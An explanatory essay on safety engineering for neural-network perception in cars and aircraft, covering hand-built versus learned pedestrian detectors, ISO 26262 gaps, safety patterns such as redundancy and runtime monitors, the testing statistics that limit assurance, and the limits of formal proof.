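# Safety engineering for learned perception systems that work as black boxes

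## Hand-built and learned perception, and what a safety pattern is

Cars with driver assistance, self-driving taxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots all need to keep track of their surroundings, such as where the lane goes, how far away the next vehicle is, and whether somebody is about to step off the kerb. The perception system is the part of the machine that turns sensor readings into statements like "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead", which the software that steers and brakes then acts on. When the perception system fails to report a person who is present, engineers call it a miss, which can be fatal on a road.

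In a classical perception pipeline, engineers write separate processing steps and choose by hand what to measure in the image and where to set the thresholds. In learned perception, a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, replaces most of those steps, and its behaviour comes from training on labelled examples. Learned perception has largely displaced the classical kind because it recognises objects better, but its mistakes are much harder to trace to a cause. This is a problem for safety engineers because their standard designs for containing a component's failures were developed for parts that people could specify and inspect.

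An example shows how hand-built and learned perception differ. A pedestrian in a dark coat stands at the edge of a road at dusk, 40 metres ahead of a car with a camera behind its windscreen.

### The pedestrian in a classical pipeline

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) introduced the best-known hand-built method for finding people. Ramalingam's *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients* explains the method's steps for students, and they are easy to follow.

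The program first filters the image. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, which cameras record imperfectly, so the program applies a fixed correction curve. It then compares each pixel with its neighbours to compute a gradient, which measures how sharply the brightness changes there and in which direction. The outline of a dark coat against a paler sky produces a line of strong gradients.

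The program next computes the features, the measurements that the rest of the program uses in place of the image. It lays a grid of small cells over a window of the picture and, in each cell, adds up the gradient strengths by direction to form a histogram. A cell over a trouser leg collects mostly upright edges, and one over a shoulder collects mostly sloping ones. Because a sunny street has stronger edges than a gloomy one, the program then rescales the histograms in each neighbourhood by the local contrast. A common formula replaces the list of numbers *v* with *v* / √(‖*v*‖² + ε²), where ‖*v*‖ is the overall edge strength in that patch and ε is a small constant that an engineer picks. Dalal and Triggs varied the stages in experiments and found that local rescaling, fine-scale gradients and fine divisions of direction all mattered.

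A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, it labels the window as containing a person. The program slides the window across the whole picture and repeats the search at several image sizes, since people nearby look larger than people far away. Several overlapping windows usually detect the same pedestrian, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring one and drops the rest. Finally, a tracker links detections from one video frame to the next, estimates where the person is heading, and bridges short gaps in detection.

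Suppose the car misses the man in the dark coat. An engineer replays the recording and looks at what each step produced. The gradient image shows a faint but complete outline, so the camera caught enough. The rescaled histograms over the coat are weak, so the problem is in the rescaling. To use invented but realistic numbers, suppose the patch had an edge strength of 100 in daylight and 5 at dusk, with ε set to 10. The formula gives 0.995 in daylight but only 0.45 at dusk, too little to bring the total over the threshold. The engineer changes ε to 1, and the dusk value rises to 0.98. But a patch of rough tarmac with an edge strength of 2 also rises, from 0.20 to 0.89, so false alarms become more likely. Still, the engineer can identify the number that caused the miss and predict roughly what else the correction will affect.

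Engineers designed and understood less of the classical pipeline than that account suggests. The classifier's weights already came from training. The 2005 work used a training collection with 1,208 pedestrians, according to *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2020). Later hand-built detectors relied on training even more. *Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection. What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) used a baseline with 2,048 small decision trees, each making three threshold comparisons. A training algorithm set those thresholds, about six thousand in all, and no engineer could have justified them one by one. The same review covered more than 40 detectors and attributed most of the progress in features to "extensive trial and error". It called for the next step to be understanding what makes good features good.

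Hand-built detectors also made baffling mistakes. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues described a detector that had marked a patch of sea water as a car, with a high score. Other detectors mistook cherries for people and buses for chairs. The researchers worked backwards from the features to images that would produce the same features, and the reconstructed sea water looked like a car. They then had paid volunteers classify image windows using only such reconstructions, with 25 people judging each window. The volunteers did no better than the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When they judged the original photographs of chairs, they made almost no mistakes. The hand-chosen features had discarded information that no classifier could recover, and Vondrick and colleagues concluded that more training data would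 probably not fix these false alarms.

One of their pictures is directly relevant to the dusk scene. It shows a man standing in a dark room, and in the reconstruction a wall, a lamp post and a chair appear behind him that a person looking at the photograph cannot make out. The features amplify faint edges everywhere, which is a side effect of the engineer lowering ε. The step-by-step structure helped researchers trace the fault to the features, but the repair was to use different features, and nobody had a theory for choosing them.

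### The same pedestrian in a learned system

To train a learned detector, a person draws a box around each object in every training image and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian" or "car", according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Missing or badly placed boxes and wrong classes can make the detector worse. Whether it will detect people in dark coats at dusk depends in large part on how many such people the annotators boxed, and how carefully.

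Training then needs a measure of error, called the loss. For each candidate box the network computes a number for every class it knows, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score that went to the correct class. If the dusk pedestrian gets 0.2 for "pedestrian", the loss is 1.61; at 0.6 it would be 0.51. The training program works out, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

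new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in that weight).

It repeats this over many images. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) describe an early and influential case in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They took a network they had already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs and continued training it on boxed objects, starting with a step size of 0.001. They used 128 image regions at a time, 32 with objects and 96 with background.

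Engineers still make choices here, and small ones can matter. Girshick and colleagues had to choose a threshold for how much a region must overlap a hand-drawn box to avoid being counted as background. Raising that threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered average precision, a standard accuracy measure, by 5 percentage points. The loss function is another choice. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that the usual loss doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is. Unless engineers add weights to it, it penalizes calling a person "road" as much as calling a bus "truck".

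In use, the trained network outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading a score of 0.9 as a 90 per cent chance of being right, for two reasons. First, networks are typically poorly calibrated, meaning that the share of boxes scored 0.9 that are correct may be far from 90 per cent, and the mismatch grows on images unlike the training data. Second, the softmax divides its total among a fixed list of classes, so an object that belongs to none of them still receives a full set of scores.

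The system passes a box to the planner only if its score reaches a threshold. If the man at dusk scores 0.42 and the threshold is 0.5, the system doesn't report him. Researchers measure such failures with the miss rate, the fraction of pedestrians present that the system fails to find. An engineer can lower the threshold to 0.4 so that the system reports the man, but it will then also report every bollard and shadow that scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

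Apart from the threshold, there is little the engineer can usefully adjust by hand. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) notes that a state-of-the-art network may contain hundreds of millions of weights, and that source code no longer describes the behaviour. Engineers can still inspect the network, since a program can print every intermediate value. Girshick and colleagues could read the first layer of their network directly (it responds to edges and colours), and they found deeper units that fired mostly on people, text or patterns of dots. But no single weight stands for "dark coat, poor light" in the way that ε stood for the contrast floor. If the engineer raises a weight until the dusk pedestrian scores 0.6, the scores in other scenes that depend on that weight also change, by amounts that nobody can work out in advance. In practice, engineers collect more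 dusk images, correct labels, adjust the loss and train again. Retraining changes a great many weights at once, so the new version may detect this pedestrian but miss somebody the old version detected. Experiments have measured how often decisions flip in this way.

### Why engineers accepted the trade

Accuracy eventually settled the choice between hand-built and learned perception. In July 2014, Omran and colleagues found that hand-built detectors and neural networks performed about equally well on the Caltech benchmark, and saw "no clear evidence" that networks learned better features for pedestrians. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) describes the benchmark as 2.5 hours of video from a car in Los Angeles, with 4,024 test frames.

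The survey by Cao and colleagues covers the following years. On pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, the best hand-built detector in the survey had a miss rate of 18.5 per cent and the best network 6.5 per cent. For people with 35 to 80 per cent of the body hidden, the best figures were 77.5 and 28.7 per cent. These rates are averages over threshold settings that allow between one false alarm per hundred images and one per image. The comparison is a little unfair to hand-built features, because most of the networks were newer and research had moved away from them by then. It is also dated, since by 2020 networks had little room left to improve on the easier part of the benchmark. Even so, being able to explain a detector's misses is a weak reason to prefer it when it misses more than three-quarters of partly hidden pedestrians.

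### Three things people mean by "black box"

The complaint that learned perception is a black box covers three separate problems, and solving one does not solve the others.

An engineer with full access to the network's weights still cannot tell from them why the man at dusk scored 0.42. Abrecht and colleagues attribute this to the large number of neurons, the non-linear operations between them, and features tuned in training that are mostly counterintuitive to humans. Methods for explaining a network's outputs address this problem.

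A learned perception system has no written specification that says, for example, which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. The National Academies report treats the training data as the specification, but adds that it will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Even if engineers could read the weights perfectly and knew what the network computes, they would still have no document against which to call it wrong. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, lists the missing specification and the opaque model as separate difficulties. Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that networks suit perception precisely because they can handle tasks that people cannot specify in writing. The classical pipeline had no definition of a pedestrian either, but it did define steps such as the gradient, which engineers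 could test one at a time.

A perception system can also be a black box because its supplier keeps information confidential. A carmaker may buy the camera and its detection software as one sealed unit, while the supplier withholds the training data, the test results and the list of known weak spots. A supplier can keep a classical pipeline just as confidential as a neural network. A contract or a regulator can require the supplier to disclose this information, but the carmaker still can't interpret the network's weights.

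### Faults, failures and the patterns that contain them

Safety engineers distinguish a fault, which is a defect inside a component, from a failure, which is the event in which the component does not deliver what it should. The badly chosen ε was a fault. It had no effect on sunny afternoons, but when the light faded it caused a failure, and the component missed the pedestrian. If a second sensor had detected him, the component's failure would not have become a failure of the whole car.

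This vocabulary fits a learned detector poorly, because the detector can miss a person even when every chip works and every line of code does what its author intended. Abrecht and colleagues use the terms of ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in the component, such as a network's poor handling of dark clothing after seeing few examples of it. A *triggering condition*, such as dusk, activates the weakness and produces an *output insufficiency*, here a missing bounding box, which may or may not lead to hazardous behaviour. In their own example, a network encounters an unfamiliar sign that orders drivers to stop. If it confuses the sign with another that also orders a stop, no harm follows.

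Poor performance at dusk should count against the system only if dusk falls within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. The car industry commonly uses a definition from the engineering body SAE, which covers weather, geography, time of day and the features of the road and traffic. A system designed for motorways in daylight and good weather should not be driving past pedestrians at dusk. It therefore needs a check that detects fading light so that it can hand over control or stop. According to the National Academies report, this check will also make errors if it relies on machine learning.

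A safety pattern is a reusable design that keeps one component's failure from causing harm. Four of them recur in work on perception.

Redundant channels do the same job in parallel, so that one can cover for another. If each of two channels misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and the misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. Two cameras behind the same windscreen don't meet that condition, because both work less well when the light fades. Losing several channels for one shared reason is called a common-cause failure. A laser scanner emits its own light, so at dusk it is a better backup for a camera than a second camera would be.

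A monitor with a fallback watches a component during operation and triggers a safe reaction when something looks wrong. Ferreira and colleagues stress that such monitors should be simple, so that engineers can trust them more than the component they watch. Their example is an industrial robot that compares its braking distance with the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. A car could use the same check. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 metres per second squared and half a second of delay, it needs about 21 metres to stop, so a monitor can order full braking whenever the laser detects something solid in the lane closer than, say, 25 metres. The monitor does not have to identify the obstacle. Ferreira and colleagues also caution that safety goals for learned perception often translate poorly into checks on raw sensor readings, and that the resulting monitor can be too conservative to use.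 For example, braking hard for every drifting plastic bag would itself be dangerous.

A plausibility check tests an output against facts that hold regardless of how the component works. For example, an object's height in pixels equals the camera's focal length in pixels times the object's real height, divided by its distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres should span about 43 pixels. A "pedestrian" who spans 200 pixels at that distance would be 8 metres tall, so the software can reject the detection. Missed detections are harder to catch this way because there is no box to measure, but a check across frames can flag a pedestrian who was detected on the kerb a tenth of a second ago and is missing from the current output.

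Graceful degradation means giving up some performance to stay safe. The National Academies report describes a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down as it approaches, which may let the system identify the object. The trip takes longer, but the car avoids a collision. This works only if the system can detect when its identification is uncertain, and confidence scores are an unreliable guide to that. Each of the other patterns also depends on an assumption about the component it protects, and a trained network often violates that assumption.

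How easily engineers can fit these patterns also depends on how the whole driving system is laid out. In a modular design, perception passes its list of objects to a module that predicts how they will move, which passes its forecast to a planner, which passes a path to the steering and brakes. At each handover, engineers can attach a monitor, compare two channels or check a pedestrian's height, and an investigator can later check whether the man at dusk was on the list. An end-to-end design trains one network to go from camera images straight to a path or to steering commands. Its advocates reasonably argue that a list of boxes discards information a good driver uses, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder, and that training the whole chain together lets the network learn from the driving task what to keep. But the network need not contain a list of objects for a monitor or an investigator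 to check. Many designs fall between the two, with networks that engineers train jointly but that still output boxes and lanes along the way. A monitor can check those outputs, though the path the car follows may not depend on them.

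## What safety patterns assume, according to analyses of the standards

Most engineers learn safety patterns from standards, which committees wrote with ordinary programmed software in mind. The main standard for cars, ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers first list the hazards, such as the car failing to brake for somebody, and give each an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which rates its risk from A (lowest) to D (highest). Software that could contribute to a hazard inherits its level, which determines how much rigour the developers must show. At level C, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation for handling errors, and at level D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

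### Where ISO 26262 and machine learning collide

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the ten parts of the standard's 2011 edition and found five places where a learned component needs different treatment from a programmed one.

The definition of a hazard covers only harm from malfunctions, but a driver who overestimates a steering assistant and stops watching the road is in danger even when the assistant works as designed. Engineers also need special tools to find the faults that a network can have and a program cannot, such as those in its training set or the arrangement of its layers. Salay and colleagues thought the resulting failures were ordinary, because a faulty network, like most faulty software, gives a wrong output for some inputs. That is true, but knowing that a detector will sometimes miss people doesn't tell engineers which people it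 will miss, and several of the patterns depend on that information.

The other three areas are more serious for perception. Training examples replace a specification, a single network may do the work of a whole system, and many of the required software techniques no longer apply.

Part 6 of the standard lists 75 such techniques, of which 34 concern individual units of software and the rest the architecture. Salay and colleagues assessed whether a team could use the unit-level techniques on a learned component and found that about 40 per cent did not apply at all. A rule against reusing variable names, for example, has no counterpart in a network. The others apply directly or after some adaptation. Testing at boundary values works unchanged because it treats the component as a black box. Fault injection, in which engineers break links or change weights at random to see what happens, also works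 unchanged. A walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together, would need adapting because they cannot follow the weights.

The 40 per cent figure somewhat overstates the problem, since many of the rules that no longer apply exist only to make code clear to a reader. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should require clarity without prescribing how to achieve it. But they found that the highly recommended techniques that still work are mostly for the lower risk levels, where they matter least.

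Salay and Czarnecki (2018) explain in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that ISO 26262 relies on enough rigour in development to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and doesn't ask developers to measure how often their software fails. Developers refine requirements into a design and the design into code, check each step against the one before, and then test the result. They therefore need a written specification and an implementation that people can read.

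Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the methods remains usable when either the specification or a readable implementation is missing. They gave each highly recommended method a weight of 2 and each recommended method a weight of 1. With readable code but no specification, 50 per cent of verification and 52 per cent of testing remained usable by weight. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, the figures were 26 and 97 per cent. A learned pedestrian detector has neither, and a method that fails when one is missing also fails when both are, so at most 26 per cent of verification and 52 per cent of testing can remain usable. These percentages are weighted counts of methods, and nobody knows how much safety each method contributes. Still, they show that better tools for explaining networks would restore much of the verification but hardly any of the testing.

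### Why "pedestrian" may have no complete specification

A complete specification allows exactly one output for every valid input, while a partial specification only rules out some outputs. Salay and Czarnecki tried to write a complete specification for "pedestrian" but could produce only a partial one.

Salay and Czarnecki began with a sufficient condition, which guarantees that something is a pedestrian: an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. It leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a van. They also gave a necessary condition, which every pedestrian must meet: being less than 8 feet tall. Bollards and dogs meet it too. An engineer could add clauses for wheelchairs and vans, but every clause would mention legs, heads or wheels, which also need definitions in a program that receives pixels. Salay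 and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

Both analyses cite psychological research suggesting that people learn everyday categories partly from rules and partly from examples. If that is right, a program that works in a human world may also have to learn from examples, and a standard that requires complete specifications would rule out the most suitable technique. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted ISO 26262 to relax this requirement for perception tasks but still require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify the task fully.

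The training set, which is always incomplete, can't fill the gap. Good performance on its examples proves little, since training adjusts the network until it fits them. The National Academies report says that safety on other inputs depends on smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should produce a response between their labels. This is hard to ensure with some learning algorithms.

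Describing the operating conditions in more detail helps only up to a point. Abrecht and colleagues note that the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite, so the operational design domain (ODD) can only be a coarse description. The world also changes after engineers write the ODD. They give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many older datasets and whose riders a detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

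Partial specifications are still useful, and one type, the invariant, needs no definition of a pedestrian. An invariant is a change to the input that should not affect the output. If *F* is the classifier and *g* adds snow to an image, the requirement is *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*. Engineers can check this on millions of image pairs without labelling any of them. However, a classifier that never reports a pedestrian passes every such test and also satisfies the height limit.

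Engineers can sometimes replace a requirement that can't be specified with a stricter one that can. Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" is specifiable, because laser or radar with ordinary signal processing can detect obstacles without recognising what they are. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a car that stops for all obstacles also stops for pedestrians. The substitution fails when a collision is unavoidable and the car has to identify which of two obstacles is a person.

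### The case against end-to-end learning

An end-to-end network is even harder to fit into ISO 26262, which expects software to consist of components with separate functions, each small enough for an assessor to understand. Salay and colleagues concluded that an end-to-end network has no such components. Researchers might find a part of the network that seems to detect lanes, but training produced that part by accident. Slightly different training data could produce a network organised in another way, and an assessment of the lane-detecting part would then be worthless. Salay and colleagues also cited theoretical work showing that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training a system with a programmed architecture. They recommended that the standard not encourage end-to-end training.

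This argument concerns whether assessors can do their work and doesn't establish whether end-to-end cars crash more often. In *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, Serban, Poll and Visser tried to compare the designs by calculation. Their perception system detected objects, labelled every pixel and estimated depth. In the version they called end-to-end, the three tasks shared a base network, and in the other each task had its own. They trained both versions on street scenes and measured how often each part was highly uncertain. From these measurements, they used a diagram of linked probabilities to calculate how often the planner would be uncertain.

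The version with separate networks had about a 10 per cent lower probability of uncertain planning. The shared network did better when Serban and colleagues assumed that the probability of disturbances in depth estimation was above roughly 0.7. The comparison is weak because much depends on how they drew the diagram. In the shared version the planner depends directly only on the pixel labels, while in the separate version it depends equally on all three tasks. Their shared network also still outputs objects and distances, so it is much less extreme than the design Salay and colleagues rejected.

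### The patterns and their assumptions

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) examines how each pattern that aircraft designers use is affected when the component inside is a neural network. *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty* (Serban) lists the properties of deep learning that undermine such patterns. The table combines their points with those of the ISO 26262 analyses.

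| Pattern | What it assumes | What goes wrong with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant channels | The channels fail independently | Similar networks have similar weaknesses, and hard scenes are hard for all of them |
| Monitor | The checker is simpler than the component and can recognise a wrong output | Nobody can specify a right output in full, and many checkers for unfamiliar images are themselves networks |
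| Backup that takes over | The component notices its own failure | A network can be wrong with a high confidence score |
| Plausibility check | A wrong output breaks some known rule | A miss leaves nothing to check, and many false detections look plausible |
| Graceful degradation | The system knows when it is uncertain | Confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| Safety envelope, which confines the network to choices known to be safe | Engineers can specify a stricter safety requirement in full | This works for "obstacle" but not whenever the car must know what the obstacle is |
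| Any pattern, after an update | The component is still the one that engineers assessed | Retraining can change the network's behaviour anywhere |

Monitors show most clearly how much depends on these assumptions. Aviation rates software from level A, for the most critical functions, to level E. Designers often build a simple monitor to level A and can then build the complicated function it checks to level C, which costs much less. Fenn and colleagues doubt that the monitor can stay simple when the function is learned.

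A monitor that sees the same inputs as the network needs a specification of roughly what the output should be, and that specification is missing. A monitor that sees only the outputs needs a rule for which outputs are safe, but an empty list of pedestrians is safe only if the road is empty, which the monitor can't determine from the list. Fenn and colleagues also consider giving the monitor its own sensor to detect conditions known to degrade the network, such as low light. A light meter is simple enough to build to level A. But such a sensor can only warn of conditions that engineers have already identified as dangerous, and the man in the dark coat may be hard to detect for reasons unrelated to the light.

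For the rest, designers turn to detectors of unfamiliar input, many of which are learned. The National Academies report explains why these are hard to trust. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network represents it as it would a familiar object, and the detector doesn't flag it. Engineers can test a detector by holding some unusual objects out of training and counting how many it flags, but the result is valid only if future surprises resemble those objects, which engineers can't check before deployment.

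Current aviation rules allow the reduction from level A to level C only if the monitor detects every failure condition of the function under all operating conditions. Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether anybody can achieve this for a neural network. They accept that monitors with a safe fallback have worked well in aircraft and cite a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, although the ground is much easier to specify than a pedestrian.

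The backup pattern has a similar difficulty because, in its basic form, the main function has to detect that its own output is missing or nonsensical and hand over to the backup. Fenn and colleagues knew of little evidence that perception software can do this. Salay and Czarnecki propose that when the detector's confidence score for an object is low, a crude rule takes over and treats anything under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This would help the man at dusk, whose score of 0.42 fell just short of the threshold, but not a pedestrian whom the network labels as a lamp post with high confidence, or one it never draws a box around.

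A pattern that comes with a mathematical proof also fails when the network misses an object, because it can only enlarge boxes that the network has drawn. Fenn and colleagues describe the method, which enlarges every box by a factor calculated from how well boxes overlapped the real objects during training. The proof guarantees that the enlarged box contains the whole object for every overlap seen in training, provided that the original box overlapped the object at all.

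Another design replaces a doubtful measurement with a worst-case value. When a network's estimate of tyre grip is too uncertain, the car uses the value for a slippery road. This is sensible for grip because engineers can establish the worst case separately. A more flexible version tolerates more uncertainty in low-risk situations, but the car then has to recognise those situations. Fenn and colleagues point out that recognising them is also a perception problem, so the argument is circular.

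Opinions differ on how much of this engineers can fix. Salay and Czarnecki judged that most of the error-detection and error-handling mechanisms in ISO 26262 work for learned components, though some work only to the extent that the component can be partially specified. Serban objected that a vision network has so many possible outputs that range checks are impossible, and that small harmful changes to an input are very hard to detect. He would rather give other components some or all of the responsibility for safety. In his example, a drone uses its altimeter to reject a detection of a bird at a height where birds don't fly. That check is itself a partial specification, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Both sides would check what they can and design the rest of the system to tolerate what they can't check. Experiments have since measured how well several of these patterns work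 with real detectors.

### Redundancy when misses are shared

Two independent channels that each miss 1 object in 1,000 jointly miss only 1 in 1,000,000. But suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as a type of clothing that was rare in both training sets. Both channels then fail together whenever the shared cause occurs, and occasionally by coincidence:

0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000.

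The pair's joint miss rate is a hundred times higher than it would be if the two channels failed independently. Adding a third channel with the same shared weakness hardly changes the rate, because shared misses account for more than 99 per cent of it. To reduce the joint rate to 2 in a million, engineers would have to cut the shared portion from a tenth of the misses to about a thousandth. To check whether they had succeeded, they would need to examine several thousand misses, and therefore several million labelled objects.

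The channels can miss the same objects without sharing a defect. If 99 per cent of objects are so easy that neither channel ever misses them, and each channel misses a tenth of the remaining 1 per cent, then each misses 1 object in 1,000 overall. If the channels also fail independently on the hard objects, their joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, which is again 1 in 10,000. Dusk, rain and partly hidden people are hard for any camera, so two networks built by teams with no contact could still produce this result.

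Salay and colleagues recommend redundant pedestrian detectors that use different types of model and different training sets, with disagreement between them treated as a warning sign. Serban argues that truly different channels are impossible, because only neural networks recognise objects well enough and all methods built from the same elements share the same weaknesses. That is too strong for a whole vehicle, because a laser or radar channel can detect an obstacle without recognising it. His objection is serious for two camera networks, and engineers can find out how often both miss the same object only by measuring it.

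### Testing, and what retraining does to it

Engineers who can't verify a network by inspection might try to show by testing alone that it is safe. Let *p* be the chance of a dangerous failure in any one hour, and suppose that the hours are independent and typical of real use. The chance of completing *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. If the network completes *n* hours without a failure, engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

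To show fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, a team needs about 300 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years to log those hours. If one failure occurs, the team needs about 470 million hours instead.

Redundancy can reduce the testing a system needs, but only if its channels fail independently. If two independent channels each fail once in 10,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Each channel then needs only 30,000 hours of failure-free testing, which a small fleet can complete in months. But confirming independence directly means testing the channels together and counting joint failures, which takes 300 million hours. Engineers who want to avoid that need some other reason to believe the channels are independent, such as different physical principles in the sensors.

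The same arithmetic applies to programmed software, which is one reason a standard would rely on rigorous development instead of measured failure rates. Neither approach is available for a learned component. According to Fenn and colleagues, the field had no broadly accepted method for determining the failure rates of machine learning components. They found one public claim to have determined such a rate for a safety-critical aviation system, but its developers had withheld their method.

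Retraining makes the problem worse because test hours are evidence about the version tested. Suppose 10,000 cars drive around the clock and the manufacturer releases a new model every three months. Each version collects about 22 million hours, which even without a failure support a claim of only one failure in about 7 million hours. Hours from earlier versions are still useful evidence if the new version behaves like the old one, but engineers have to demonstrate that it does. Salay and colleagues warn that training can produce a different network even from identical data, and that two networks may behave alike while differing greatly inside. To see what has changed, engineers therefore have to compare outputs on a large set of test cases. They can't compare the weights the way a programmer would compare two versions of a source file.

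The National Academies report argues that vehicles in an open world will keep meeting new kinds of objects, and that their developers must keep collecting data and retraining to handle them. If a manufacturer freezes the model instead, its past test hours still apply to that model, but they gradually become less representative of the conditions its vehicles meet.

### What mathematical proof can establish

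A proof could in principle replace the missing hours, because it covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. The usual proof about a vision network covers small changes to one image. It shows that for an image *x* and distance *r*, the network assigns the same class to every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *r*, where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.

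Such a guarantee is narrow. For a grey image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, a proof for *r* = 1 allows each pixel to vary by 0.001 if the change is spread evenly. That is about a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit camera records. Darkening the whole picture by 1 per cent of the brightness range is a change of distance 10, far outside the guarantee. The proof also shows only that the class stays the same, so if the network was wrong about the original image, it is provably wrong about every image within the guaranteed distance.

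The size of the network is the other obstacle to a proof. Many networks are built from units that are either on or off, and for any one pattern of these states the network is a simple linear formula. A proof has to cover every pattern that the permitted inputs can produce. A network with 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Clever methods rule out most of these without checking each one, but 300 units is tiny for a vision network. The 2025 National Academies report concluded that the methods do not scale to large, deep networks and that verification has to rely on testing, though it gave no number of units at which the methods stop working.

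Proof works better where the inputs are few and have a clear meaning. Fenn and colleagues describe a design for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft that uses several networks alongside a lookup table. The table handles the situations in which the networks perform poorly, and formal verification shows where the two agree. The table could do the entire job by itself, and the networks mainly save memory and power. The design depends on having such a table, and none exists for detecting pedestrians in images.

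In April 2024 a group of researchers and industrial engineers discussed these limits at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* that the participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. They preferred to apply proof to monitors and safety wrappers, and noted that it had already succeeded on decision-making and path-planning components. They also thought faster computers would not close the gap between a safety requirement about pedestrians and the pixels a network processes, since there is no accepted way to translate one into the other.

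A proof about a planner depends on assumptions about the output of its perception system. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) tried to state those assumptions explicitly and measure whether they hold. They treat the vision network as a black box and record how its estimates differ from the truth. They use these records to build a simplified model of the system in which each probability is a range wide enough to allow for the limited data. A program then calculates the worst-case probability that the modelled system violates a safety requirement. They also collect runs in a new environment and estimate the probability that the model still covers what happens there.

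The resulting guarantee has two parts, the second conditional on the first. To use invented numbers, there might be an 80 per cent chance that the model fits the new environment, and if it does, the system stays safe at least 95 per cent of the time. The network can be of any size because the method doesn't use its internal workings. However, the method is limited by the complexity of the surrounding system, whose controls and physics engineers must know exactly. Peper and colleagues demonstrated it on an artificial route-following task and on a standard simulated problem in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The car's state consists of just its position and speed. The vision network estimated only the position, and the simulator supplied the true speed.

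## Experiments on decisions that change without an obvious cause

Engineers can plan around a detector that always misses people in dark coats at dusk more easily than one whose misses are inconsistent. An inconsistent detector may find a person in one video frame and miss him in the next, or start missing him after an update that raised its overall accuracy. Researchers have studied these changes in three situations: when the picture changes slightly, when a team repeats the training with the same data and settings, and when a team releases a new version.

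### Moving the picture by one pixel

A moving car's camera hardly ever records a pedestrian on exactly the same pixels twice. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) gave 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, to each of six pretrained convolutional networks, which search a picture by sliding small filters across it. They then moved each photograph by one pixel and checked whether the network's top answer changed.

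When Azulay and Weiss cropped the photographs as in ordinary training, the shift changed the answer for about 5 to 14 per cent of them, depending on the network. When they shrank each photograph and surrounded it with black, the shift changed up to 30 per cent of answers. People can't see the difference between the shifted and unshifted versions. Azulay and Weiss applied the same kind of shift to every photograph and never searched for the most damaging one. The test with black borders was harsh because the networks had not trained on such pictures, so the lower figures are a better guide to ordinary use.

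The main cause is subsampling. A filter that responds to wheels runs at every position, so moving the picture should only move the responses. But to save computation, several layers of the network keep only some of the responses, for example every second one. Suppose the filter responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre. The network then keeps the response if the wheel falls on an even-numbered pixel and discards it otherwise. By its last layers, one of the six networks kept only one position in 60 in each direction, so Azulay and Weiss expected its answer to be perfectly stable for only one shift in 3,600.

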